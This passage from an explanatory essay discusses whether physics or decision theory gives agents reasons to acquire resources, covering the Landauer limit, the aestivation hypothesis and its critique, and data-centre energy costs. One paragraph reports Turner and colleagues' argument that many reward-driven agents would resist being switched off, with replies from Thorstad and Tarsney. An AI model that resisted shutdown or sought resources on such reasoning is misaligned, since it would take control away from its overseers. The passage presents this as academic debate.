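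Thermal noise is a very small obstacle for a bit that flips once a second. Reducing ε to one in a trillion takes at least 27.6 kT per second, or 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts. At that point, a tiny concern for humans would outweigh anything the agent could gain by using more energy to counter the noise. Wars, accidents and rivals could leave a much larger ε, and reducing those risks might take far more resources. The strength of the incentive to acquire resources depends on the remaining risks and on how much the agent values other things.

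Another theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, does not involve energy. Its agents move between states and receive rewards. Thorstad says Turner and colleagues aim to show that most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. Since being switched off closes nearly every option, many such agents would also resist shutdown. Thorstad replies that keeping options open is not the same as seeking power over humanity.

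Neither side's argument depends on the thermodynamic minimum. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also uses decision theory instead of physics and takes a position between the two. Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is useful for many goals is at least partly true, but may have limited value for prediction.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues describe a case in which the Landauer floor would determine strategy. The floor is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling as it expands. The background radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 3 kelvin. In about 1.4 trillion years it will approach a final temperature of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. At that temperature, a joule could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now.

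A civilisation that wanted to maximise computation would therefore gather resources early, then wait. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, the term for sleeping through a hot summer, and suggest that it could explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens. They calculate that converting the Earth's mass to energy in the far future could power more computation than using up the whole observable universe today.

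The gain would probably be smaller in practice. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, quantum tunnelling causes more errors than heat does, so further cooling prevents few errors. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years. A civilisation that stopped waiting then would gain a factor of about 300 million instead of 10³⁰.

Even in this argument, the reason to acquire more resources comes from the goal. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources, and use computation as a measure of the value a civilisation could create. They note that a civilisation with limited wants could stay at home and satisfy them eventually. But that would be risky, because a more expansive civilisation might arrive first.

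Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the case for waiting rests on a mistake. It assumes that the entropy from erasing bits must go into the background radiation. A civilisation could instead put it into anything that has not yet reached its maximum entropy. If such a store has entropy S and could hold at most S_max at the same energy, it can absorb the entropy of

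N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

random bits. The temperature of the sky does not appear in this formula. Take a litre of water at 300 kelvin and another at 280. An ideal heat engine running between them could power the erasure of about 5 × 10²³ bits before both reached 290 kelvin. Waiting for space to cool would not increase that number.

The civilisation therefore has no reason to wait until it has taken control of all accessible matter and used up all the differences within it. Suppose everything it controls has by then settled at a temperature T_R. If the background is at a lower temperature T, the number of further erasures is at most

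N = (C / k ln 2) [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)],

where C is the heat capacity of the matter. When T_R is 100 times T, the expression in square brackets is about 94. When T_R is 10,000 times T, it is about 9,990. Waiting now pays. Using each small temperature difference as soon as it appears yields almost nothing, because halving the size of each step doubles the number of steps but quarters the erasures from each one.

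Bennett and colleagues also describe a way to avoid this wait. The civilisation could build a large insulated box around some of the background radiation. As the universe outside cooled, the radiation inside would stay warmer, and the civilisation could store entropy there without losing the benefit of a colder future. It could keep building boxes as long as it could find matter for the walls.

This gives the civilisation a reason to control inert matter that would otherwise be useless as a source of energy. It is the clearest case in which thermodynamics provides a reason to expand. The same reasoning applies to goals other than computing, such as rearranging galaxies as works of art. But it applies only to goals large enough to use up everything else, and Bennett and colleagues are unsure whether the incentive to wait would remain in a more realistic model of the universe.

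On the transfer of entropy, their reply is more convincing than the original argument because it follows from the ordinary second law and needs no special kind of fuel. Sandberg told them they had summarised the original argument fairly.

### What drives the data-centre boom

Today's demand for computing has little to do with temperature or the thermodynamic minimum. Ostrovsky attributes the growth in AI's energy use to larger models and more users. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, and the revenue of the fastest-growing frontier AI company had been rising about tenfold a year. Companies use the savings from better chips and software to build more capable models, which attract more customers.

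Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train the most advanced models has been doubling every year. The record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. In 2025, data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data.

Energy is still a small part of the cost. Epoch AI models a typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment:

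1. The equipment runs at 71 per cent of its capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads multiply its energy use by 1.14. The average power is therefore 0.81 gigawatts.
2. Over a year, this comes to 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours.
3. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $590 million.

The total annual cost is $8.5 billion, including the cost of the chips and buildings spread over their working lives. Electricity makes up about 7 per cent of this. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, the annual total would be about $13 billion and electricity's share would be 4.5 per cent. If it lasted seven years, the total would be $7 billion and the share 8.4 per cent. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) similarly reports that power makes up about a tenth of the $0.78 hourly cost of a single AI chip.

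All AI computing would use 500 watts at the Landauer benchmark, which would cost about $365 a year at Epoch AI's electricity price. Companies buy far more electricity than that because their chips need it. Free electricity would cut the cost of the model data centre by only 7 per cent.

A lack of power in the right place can still delay construction. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies have struggled to get grid connections and have turned to generating power on site, mostly from natural gas. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Since electricity costs so much less than the chips, Ostrovsky expects that operators who can afford the chips will probably find a way to power them.
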